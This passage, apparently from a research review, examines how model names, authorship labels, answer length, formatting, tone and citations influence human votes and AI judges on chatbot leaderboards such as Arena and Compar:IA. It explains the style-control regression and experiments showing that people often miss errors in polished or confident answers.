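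Two other experiments give somewhat better evidence that names affect behaviour. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) called a decision aid either an "algorithm" or a "chatbot". People preferred the word "algorithm" and were more likely to follow a system called that. Ma and colleagues found small effects on physical performance. People missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the "new" keyboard. The label also affected how people who were keener on new technology judged the products.

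Morabito and colleagues suggest why a label might affect results in some tasks but not in others. When a person must decide whether to take an AI's advice, trust directly affects whether the final answer is right, so an undeserved good reputation would lead people to accept more wrong answers. When a person writes with a model, the model produces a draft whether or not the person trusts it, so opinions of the model can change while the quality of the work stays the same.

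### Human or AI authorship

Many more experiments have tested how telling people that an AI wrote a text changes their ratings of it. They compare AI with human writers rather than one model with another, but they often isolate the label's effect by using the same text under both labels. They also show that a label can lower the ratings of answers that people otherwise prefer.

Parshakov and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI*, paired human answers to 25 questions from Quora and Stack Overflow with answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. They asked 846 people to choose between the answers and told a randomly selected half which was which. People who knew the source still chose the AI answers most of the time, although the title suggests otherwise. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%. If 40% of people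 would have chosen the human answer without labels, labels would raise that share to just under 43%.

Even this small shift is uncertain. Parshakov and colleagues grouped participants by gender when calculating margins of error, which leaves very few groups and can make a result look more precise than it is. The effect also appeared among men but not clearly among women. The AI answers were longer on average, so the experiment can't show whether people preferred their style or their substance.

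Other studies found that labels affected some judgments and not others. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues) found that people trusted the same information more when a label attributed it to a human. Eye-tracking showed that they relied heavily on the label. *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae, 2024) gave people news, travel advice, health information and jokes, all written by humans but labeled as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with AI assistance. When people thought AI was involved, they were less satisfied and thought less of the creator, but they judged the content itself no differently. Whether a survey finds a label effect can therefore depend on which of these judgments it asks about.

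The penalty may be more consistent for creative writing. PsyPost reported on experiments in which readers judged stories more negatively overall when they knew a computer had been involved. The researchers had wondered whether readers might like some things more and others less, but they found only a drop in appreciation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that AI models acting as judges also respond to labels, favouring answers labelled "new" over answers labelled "old".

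People form beliefs about who wrote something even without a label. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose between unlabeled advertisements made by humans and by an AI, and they chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. Among those who correctly identified the AI's advertisement, the odds of choosing it were only 0.40 times as high as among those who took it for human work. Suspecting an AI may have put them off, or they may have disliked an advertisement first and then guessed that an AI had made it. Only an experiment that assigns labels at random can distinguish these explanations.

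### Company names

The effect of a company's name is less well tested than the effect of a version or performance tier. There appears to be no published experiment in which people judge identical chatbot answers under different companies' names. Morabito and colleagues changed the model's name only within a family, so GPT users always saw a GPT name and Claude users always saw a Claude name. They also didn't ask what participants already thought of those models. Klesel and Messer invented the name GREGALE to keep opinions about real companies out of their experiment.

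Surveys suggest that products which seem equally easy to use can have very different reputations. In May 2026, the research firm MeasuringU surveyed 420 US users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the design company ZURB. Ratings of ease and usefulness ranged only from 77.8 for Grok to 83.3 for ChatGPT, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Scores differed much more on the Net Promoter Score, which is the share of users who are very likely to recommend a product minus the share who are unlikely to. Claude scored 28% and ChatGPT 7%. The gap between them had been 4 points a year earlier.

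Everyone in the survey knew which product they were rating, so brand reputation could explain a gap like this. So could real differences between the models, features of the apps or the kinds of people who use each one. A usability questionnaire also doesn't test whether answers are correct, and two chatbots can be equally easy to use even if one is much better at difficult work.

People can also use a company's name to judge who might see what they write, which they can't learn from the quality of an answer. In interviews for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a Chinese graduate student said she generally used the Chinese model DeepSeek because she preferred to keep her information in China. When she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more because she thought the Chinese government wouldn't see what she had written. These reasons would apply even if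 both gave her the same answer.

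## How much style sways blind votes

Voters who can't see the models' names can still see the style of their answers, and longer answers tend to win. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. That share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI, a data company, describes a similar pattern on its own blind voting site in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

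These win rates don't measure how much length sways voters. If stronger models also write longer answers, those answers could win because of their substance. Arenas try to separate the effects of substance and style with style control, which accounts for both which models wrote the answers and how the answers differ in style.

### The formula behind style control

Style control extends the Bradley-Terry formula, and the extension is easiest to follow in terms of odds. With e in place of 10, and β for a model's rating on that scale, the ordinary formula becomes:

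ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B

Logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possibilities, estimates the ratings from a table with one row per vote and one column per AI model. Each row has +1 for the model whose answer was on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. A final column has 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did.

Style control adds a column for each style feature:

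ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the number of bold phrases. Each γ (gamma), a style coefficient, measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. The computer estimates the ratings and the style coefficients together. When two answers have the same style, every z is zero and only the ratings remain. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) therefore describes the adjusted ratings as an estimate of what people would prefer "if everyone has the same style".

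The regression can estimate γ separately from the ratings because the same models are compared many times and their style varies between prompts. Suppose model A usually uses more bold text than model B. If A wins more often when its lead in bold text is larger than usual, γ is positive, and the regression attributes some of A's wins to bold text rather than to A's rating. If A wins equally often however much bold text it uses, γ is close to zero and A's rating hardly changes.

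A hundred extra tokens and a hundred extra headings are very different amounts of style, so the differences need a common unit. Researchers divide each one by its standard deviation across all votes, which makes one unit of z a typical gap between two answers. Arena first converts the difference into a proportion:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

A 520-token answer compared with a 500-token one scores 20/1,020, or about 0.02. A 40-token answer compared with a 20-token one scores 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. In their study of Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the difference without first dividing it by the combined length, so their coefficients are not comparable with Arena's.

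Each standard deviation of difference in a style feature multiplies a model's odds of winning by e^γ, where γ is the feature's coefficient. The Compar:IA estimate for bold text, with other formatting held equal, is γ = 0.174, which means 19% higher odds. If two models have equal ratings, this raises the odds from 1 to 1.19 and the chance of winning from 50% to 1.19/2.19, or 54.3%. On the usual rating scale, that equals 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points. Including length and language in the calculation lowers the estimate to 11% higher odds, which gives a 52.6% chance of winning and about 18 points.

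Style control still assumes that each model has a single rating. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes on Arena don't fit this assumption when the two models are similar. Style terms don't fix this, because they add to or subtract from the rating gap between two models, whereas similarity changes the scale of the gap.

### From length to emoji

Arena introduced style control in August 2024. *Does style matter?*, a post from LMSYS, the research group behind the site, began with the puzzle of why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why the Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The group added length, headings, bold text and lists as features in the regression.

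GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while a version of GPT-4o stayed first. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, or about 28% higher odds per standard deviation. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 2% to 3% higher odds.

The features overlapped, however. Long answers also tend to contain lists, so the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out. Formatting could also matter for some models despite its small coefficient, because the coefficient reflects a typical gap in style and some models' habits are far from typical. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

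By spring 2025, new models on the site had become noticeably more cheerful. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April by LMArena (now Arena), added emoji counts and tone to the four earlier features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned the experimental Maverick to appeal to voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

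Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did better than negative ones. Arena attributed this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult.

The coefficients were much smaller than these win rates might suggest. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the coefficient for emoji was practically zero. The win rates don't account for length or for which model wrote the answer, so cheerful answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models.

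One of LMArena's own examples shows how easily tone and substance get mixed up. To illustrate a negative tone, the post gives an answer to a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The answer complains that part of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A vote against that answer would count as a vote against negative tone, even if the voter objected only to the arithmetic.

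### What went with winning on Compar:IA

The most detailed recent evidence comes from France. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 decisive French-language votes on 116 models, counting only the text a voter could see when voting. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for each standard deviation of difference, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting held equal | With length and language also held equal |
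|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that have all the necessary measurements. In those same votes, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% with only formatting held equal, so the smaller sample isn't what lowered the figure.

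The numbers shrink from left to right because the features tend to appear together. An answer with many headings usually has bold text and lists too, so the estimate for a feature tested on its own includes some of the effect of the others. When features are tested together, each estimate depends on which others are in the regression. For the same reason, the figure for bold text alone understates what a heavily formatted answer might gain. If one answer is a standard deviation above another in each of bold text, headings, lists and emoji, the estimates in the middle column multiply to 1.43. Between equal models, that gives the more formatted answer a 58.9% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 62 points.

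Vocabulary variety had the largest association in the last column. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by calculating the proportion of distinct words in each stretch of 50 tokens and averaging the results over the whole answer. A single proportion for the full answer would penalise long texts, which repeat words like "the" more often. The association remained when the team removed common function words (+11.7%) or words with capital letters (+13.3%), the latter being a rough way to exclude names.

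A varied vocabulary can reflect either style or substance. The writing may be lively, or the answer may give specific terms and examples where the other answer repeats one general point. In the second case, the voter is responding to substance. Bold text is more clearly style, since removing it doesn't change the words.

### Large moves in rank and small moves in rating

Adjusting for all the features together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. Models that used a lot of formatting mostly fell, and plainer ones rose.

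| Model | Rank before and after adjusting for formatting | Places gained or lost after the full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3rd to 24th | −33 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9th to 33rd | −35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37th to 56th | −48 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45th to 27th | +43 |
| o4-mini | 76th to 63rd | +28 |

The live Compar:IA leaderboard, which uses different data and its own version of style control, showed similarly large changes in rank. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and 1st with it, while Mistral Medium 2508 went from 2nd to 28th.

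The underlying changes in rating were smaller than these moves suggest. When dozens of models have similar ratings, a change of a few points can move one past many others. The raw ratings and the ratings adjusted for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that the two sets of ratings disagreed in only 5.3% of votes about which of the two models was better.

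Style is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between models, but it could easily decide the order of close ones. The 18 to 30 points for bold text are small compared with GPT-4-Turbo's lead of about 131 points over an older GPT-4 in Arena's early data. They could reverse the order of two new releases that are 15 points apart.

### Shorter and longer conversations

Bold text had a much weaker association with winning in conversations with more than one question. With other formatting held equal, a standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single question and 7.4% higher odds after several. Between equal models, that means a 56.5% chance of winning after a single question and 51.8% after several. (These calculations trimmed extreme differences in style, so the results don't average out to the 19.0% in the table.) With length and language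 also held equal, the increase in odds fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. For vocabulary variety, it fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference that could be chance.

Voters chose how long to continue their conversations, so there are at least two possible explanations for formatting mattering less in longer ones. Formatting may matter most when voters have little else to go on, and after several questions they have seen whether each model follows instructions, retains what they said and responds to corrections. Or the people who continued may have been less interested in bold text from the start, perhaps because they had a harder problem, cared more about the answer or found both first replies disappointing. In that case, they would have ignored it after one question too.

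Part of the fall may also come from how the study measured formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues counted bold phrases over the whole conversation and used the same unit for short and long conversations. Ten extra bold phrases are more noticeable in one reply than spread across five. This can't explain the whole fall, since the association for lists hardly changed and the one for emoji grew.

A better test would show people the same content with and without formatting, after one question or after several. If formatting matters less once people know more about the models, adding it should change fewer votes in the longer conversations.

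### The task and the instructions

The association also varied by task. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds for advice requests and 34.7% higher odds for summaries. For translations, it was associated with 11.8% lower odds, though this could be chance. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by task using simple keyword rules, which left about a third unsorted, so the exact order of tasks means little. Still, it makes sense that readers would value emphasis more in advice than in translations.

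Style may also matter more when both answers are good enough. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on models that can interpret images, found that controlling for style changed the rankings heavily for image captions. Voters also chose "both are bad" less often for captions than for any other kind of question. The paper suggests that when both captions are reasonable, people may pick the one whose style they prefer. This resembles the beer experiments, where labels seemed to matter most among similar products.

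In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-playing replies using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The winning reply was the longer one in only 51.05% of comparisons, but the median difference in length was just three tokens, so length had little chance to influence the choices. The study also differed from an ordinary arena in its task, its criteria and the need for justification, so it is impossible to tell whether careful instructions would reduce the preference for length in an ordinary arena.

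### Coefficients from a smaller arena

Huang and colleagues used Arena's formula and features in October 2026, so their coefficients are easier to compare with the original 2024 ones. Ten AI agents had each trained a chatbot from the same unfinished model. Visitors to an AI conference in San Francisco and people online then compared these chatbots and one that NVIDIA had made from the same model. The agents trained their chatbots further before a second round of voting. The brackets in the table give the 95% interval, a range of plausible values.

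| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In the first round, an increase of one standard deviation in list items was associated with about 34% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in bold text with about 25% higher odds. In the second round, bold text had no association with winning, while length had a strong one. This difference doesn't show that voters' preference for bold text changed in two weeks. There were so few votes that the first-round increase for bold text could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the second round used different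 questions and newly trained chatbots. Both rounds support the general finding that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, but they can't establish how much each feature contributes.

In the first round, style control reduced the rating gap between the best and worst of the agents' chatbots from 365 points to 208. It also erased the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's chatbot had held over the best of them. These chatbots probably differed from one another in style much more than leading commercial models do, so style control had a larger effect to remove.

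### Bias or quality

Arenas calculate style control the same way but disagree about what it removes. Scale AI presents it as a correction for bias that brings rankings closer to the models' underlying capabilities. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare medical answers, uses it to remove differences in presentation that the paper considers spurious. One feature it controls for is whether an answer contains citations, which a doctor might reasonably want to check a claim. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French platform, says the influence of style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

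Style control removes a bias if presentation sways people regardless of content, but it removes some of the quality that voters noticed if stronger models also write more clearly and fully.

Arena makes the same kind of adjustment for answer position, a much less controversial bias. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in one new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, so in May the site added a term for position to its formula. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so subtracting the advantage loses no information about quality. Bold text and length are harder to adjust for because they come from the same model as the content.

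A small causal diagram shows the difficulty. It has three arrows:

- substance → vote: people choose an answer because it is correct or complete.
- substance → style: an answer that makes six good points is longer than one that makes two, and more likely to have a list.
- style → vote: people choose an answer because of how it looks.

Style control is supposed to remove the direct effect of style on votes. But voting records contain each answer's style and the result, not how good its substance was. Style and winning can be correlated because style sways voters, or because both are related to substance.

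In a hypothetical set of 200 votes between two equally good models, A and B, A's answer has more bold text in 100 votes and B's has more in the other 100. In each group, the answer with more bold text wins 60 times. Perhaps the voters like bold text, or perhaps each model uses more of it in answers with more useful points, and the voters like the points. Both explanations would produce the same voting records and the same coefficient for bold text.

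Suppose a new version of A uses more bold text in every answer and wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of about 70 rating points. Style control would remove that lead. That would be right if voters just liked bold text, but it would erase a real improvement if the new version was also making more useful points in every answer.

Including the models' ratings in the formula doesn't solve the problem. A rating reflects how well a model's answers do on average, but not whether a particular answer was more complete than usual. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method, using the example of a reasoning question, where a model that writes out its reasoning produces a longer answer and is also more likely to be correct.

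Some evidence fits the idea that length often reflects completeness. On Compar:IA, a standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. This could be because very short answers leave out things people need, or because voters simply dislike short answers. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, 21% of the lowest-rated chatbot's answers were under 150 characters, about a sentence or two. Style control raised that chatbot's rating by 91 points, treating its brevity as if it were only a matter of style.

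The effect of waiting time is harder to interpret. Scale AI found that answers which took longer to load were more likely to win, even after accounting for length and formatting. It suggested that people may be biased towards slow answers because they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are also slower, and in the same data the slower "thinking" versions of Claude did better on difficult questions. The paper on the French platform raises the possibility that people instead prefer fast answers because they seem more fluent or reliable.

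Zilinskas and colleagues tried three further checks, but none settled whether formatting itself wins votes. Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (correlation 0.60), which could mean that good models format more or that voters favor formatting. Bold text had a stronger association among low-rated models than among high-rated ones, but the ratings used to group the models came from the same votes. The models that used the most formatting also lost the most from style control (correlation −0.98), which confirms that the calculation worked as intended but not that the lost points were undeserved.

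Even an experiment that varied the formatting and kept the content fixed would not fully resolve the dispute, because bold text might win votes by helping people find what they need. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use would want a ranking to include that benefit, but someone asking whether a new model is more capable would not, since the formatting doesn't help the model solve anything.

The adjusted ranking doesn't measure capability alone either, because it still comes from votes and keeps the influence of any style feature that nobody measured, such as humour. Zilinskas and colleagues also found no clear evidence that it agrees better with benchmarks than the raw ranking does. Both Arena and Compar:IA now show the adjusted ranking by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position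 depends on how it presents its answers.

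## Whether people notice errors in well-presented answers

Researchers can separate the effects of style and substance in an experiment, unlike in voting records, by controlling both the content and presentation of each answer. They can add errors to a polished answer and see whether readers like it less, or present the same content in two layouts and see whether readers prefer one.

### Answers with planted errors

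Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways, each at about 100 words and again at about 50. One answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The other two answers had no factual errors but imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

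Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 crowd workers judged all of them. They chose one answer or a tie, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons after two training sessions. They were not specialists in the topics. Two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also acted as judges. The table shows the resulting ratings for the main versions, on the usual 400-point scale.

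| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

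Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors 55 points above short, correct ones, which gives the flawed answers an expected win rate of about 58%, counting a tie as half a win. The experts rated the short, correct answers 137 points higher, which gives those answers an expected win rate of about 69%.

In the crowd's ratings, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. Careless clicking can't fully explain this, because it would shrink both gaps. Part of the 121-point drop may be because shorter answers contain less information. Still, few people would consider the advice about coffee a smaller fault than brevity if they noticed it.

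The paper also reports that answers with factual errors scored higher than ungrammatical ones, but the difference among crowd judges was only 10 points, which is practically a tie. The two AI judges penalised bad grammar more than major errors, while the experts penalised major errors more.

The crowd may have cared about accuracy without noticing the errors. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd rated correct answers only 26 points above answers with several major errors, compared with a gap of 217 points among the experts. Asking crowd workers to judge accuracy was evidently not enough to make them find the mistakes.

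The experts missed errors too. A single minor error lowered their rating of an answer by only 25 points, perhaps because readers can't tell that a name is invented without looking it up. Their ratings are also imprecise, because 200 comparisons spread over 66 pairs of versions leave only about three per pair. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, so their advantage over the crowd could come from training, education or taking more time.

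These results suggest that votes can greatly understate a real improvement. Suppose a new model stops making several major errors per answer, but its answers are as long and polished as the old model's. Based on the ratings in the table, it would win about 59% of comparisons judged by the crowd and 83% of those judged by the experts.

### Confident wording

Tone can also affect whether people notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple, or complex and technical. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers told them to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google, and checked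 300 of the answers themselves.

| Style of the answers | Crowd marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The style instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they sounded. Cautious answers, for example, tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is therefore less well controlled than Wu and Aji's, but the difference in content can't easily explain the result. The crowd marked errors in authoritative answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, even though the researchers counted about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. Complex language did not significantly change how often the crowd marked errors.

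The researchers' percentages are based on roughly 60 answers per style, so 12.5% and 24.6% are only about 6 and 14 answers. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The crowd's low figures may partly reflect how the researchers combined several people's marks. In the first experiment they used the most common verdict, so an error that only one person in four noticed would count as missed. But these limitations don't explain why the crowd marked fewer errors in confident answers than in cautious ones.

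A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.68). This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

Both experiments date from 2023, although Wu and Aji's final paper appeared in 2025. Hosking and colleagues' error rates are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Wu and Aji's results depend less on the model because they planted the errors, but readers have since had several more years of experience with chatbots.

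More recent experiments suggest this experience hasn't solved the problem. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. In the last round, some participants unknowingly received a different assistant that gave wrong answers. Among those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%. They were slightly less confident than people who had watched it, but having an AI assistant barely affected their confidence.

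*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI help answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right when accuracy had no consequences for them. The AI's advice was usually wrong, so it must have kept some people from giving correct answers they would have given without it. The advice also made people more confident.

Both experiments show that people accept plausible wrong answers, but neither compared styles, so they don't measure how much presentation contributes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth et al., 2024) gives more direct evidence about style. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was, people got better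 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The same answer with and without formatting

The evidence that people favour formatting for its own sake is weaker. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, mainly tested AI judges but also ran a small check with people. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. They saw each pair with the formatting displayed and the positions randomised, and chose the answer they would rather read and use.

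One of the two human readers chose the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. The two agreed on 53% of the pairs, only slightly above chance. On the same pairs, four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the four have a bias toward formatting that human readers don't share.

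The check suggests that some AI judges favor markdown more than these two readers did, but it can't show that people in general are indifferent to it. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true preference could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. That range includes both 50%, which would mean no preference, and the 58.9% that the French voting data implied for a heavily formatted answer against an equally good plain one. Reliably distinguishing a true preference of 57% from 50% would take about 400 independent choices. This study had 60, made by two people who judged the same 30 pairs, and one of them had designed the study.

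The low agreement of 53% is also consistent with a moderate preference for markdown. If two people each chose markdown 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the pairs. The low agreement does suggest that these two readers had no strong shared view about which answers needed formatting.

### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied medical answers, where undetected errors could do harm. They took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the online health service HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the main blind experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing where they came from.

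| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
| How well people understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 |

People rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and the small differences could be due to chance. They also said they were about as likely to follow the AI's advice as the doctors'. The doctors' answers were of similar length but significantly harder to understand, and some had typing errors and abrupt sentences, so the AI's clearer writing may have made up for its weaker advice.

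However, the study didn't vary the writing and the advice separately, and the three groups of answers responded to different questions. Comparing the two groups of AI answers is a more useful way to judge whether people notice errors, because the same model wrote both. The more accurate answers got higher ratings on all three measures of quality, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the five-point scales. The significant differences the paper reports are between the high-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers, so it is unclear whether people could tell good AI advice from bad.

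The "low accuracy" group could also include answers that no physician had called inaccurate. The physicians could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in that group. Knowing the source may have made them stricter. In a further test, three of these four physicians knew which answers came from the AI and rated them as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know, found no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that the public gave high ratings to advice that physicians doubted, but not that people couldn't tell dangerous advice from sound advice.

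### Citations that don't support the answer

A citation looks like evidence, but readers have to open it to check whether it supports the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 blind votes on chatbots that search the web. Using the same method as style control, they found that answers with more citations were more likely to win. Each standard unit of difference in citations was associated with about 23% higher odds of winning (a coefficient of 0.209).

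For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI system check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. Answers that cited Wikipedia, however, did slightly worse. In the losing answers that the researchers inspected, the Wikipedia pages were sometimes too broad or out of date for the question.

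Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. As with length and formatting, answers with more citations may also have more substance.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant search results as citations, while others saw links left over from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. But they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so some of them must have noticed a difference.

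Ding and colleagues' participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, although Search Arena's voters seemed to favour answers with more citations. The setting may explain the difference, because arena voters see two answers side by side and can easily compare their number of sources, while Ding and colleagues' participants rated one answer at a time.

Participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have exposed bad sources, or people may have checked because they already had doubts.

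### The cost of checking

People probably miss errors because they can see at a glance whether an answer is long, tidy and confident, but have to work to assess its substance. The Berkeley students who fact-checked Chatbot Arena's answers needed three to five minutes per comparison. Arena visitors get no reward for spending that time, and if well-presented answers are usually also better, judging by presentation is a reasonable shortcut.

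The share of readers who check answers can change which answer wins, even if readers' taste for polish stays the same. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but polished. Readers who check always choose the correct one, and readers who don't check choose the polished one 60% of the time. If 10% of readers check, the correct answer gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46% of the votes. If half of them check, it gets 70%.

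Hosking and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Crowd workers agreed much more about whether a model had refused to answer, which is obvious, than about whether it had made a factual error. Refusals also lowered overall quality scores far more than factual errors did. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. People rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the answers. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of specific errors.

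The explanation also predicts that people will notice more errors when checking is easier or more worthwhile. Paying for accuracy seems to help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people who earned a reward for correct answers relied on the AI less and overruled it more often.

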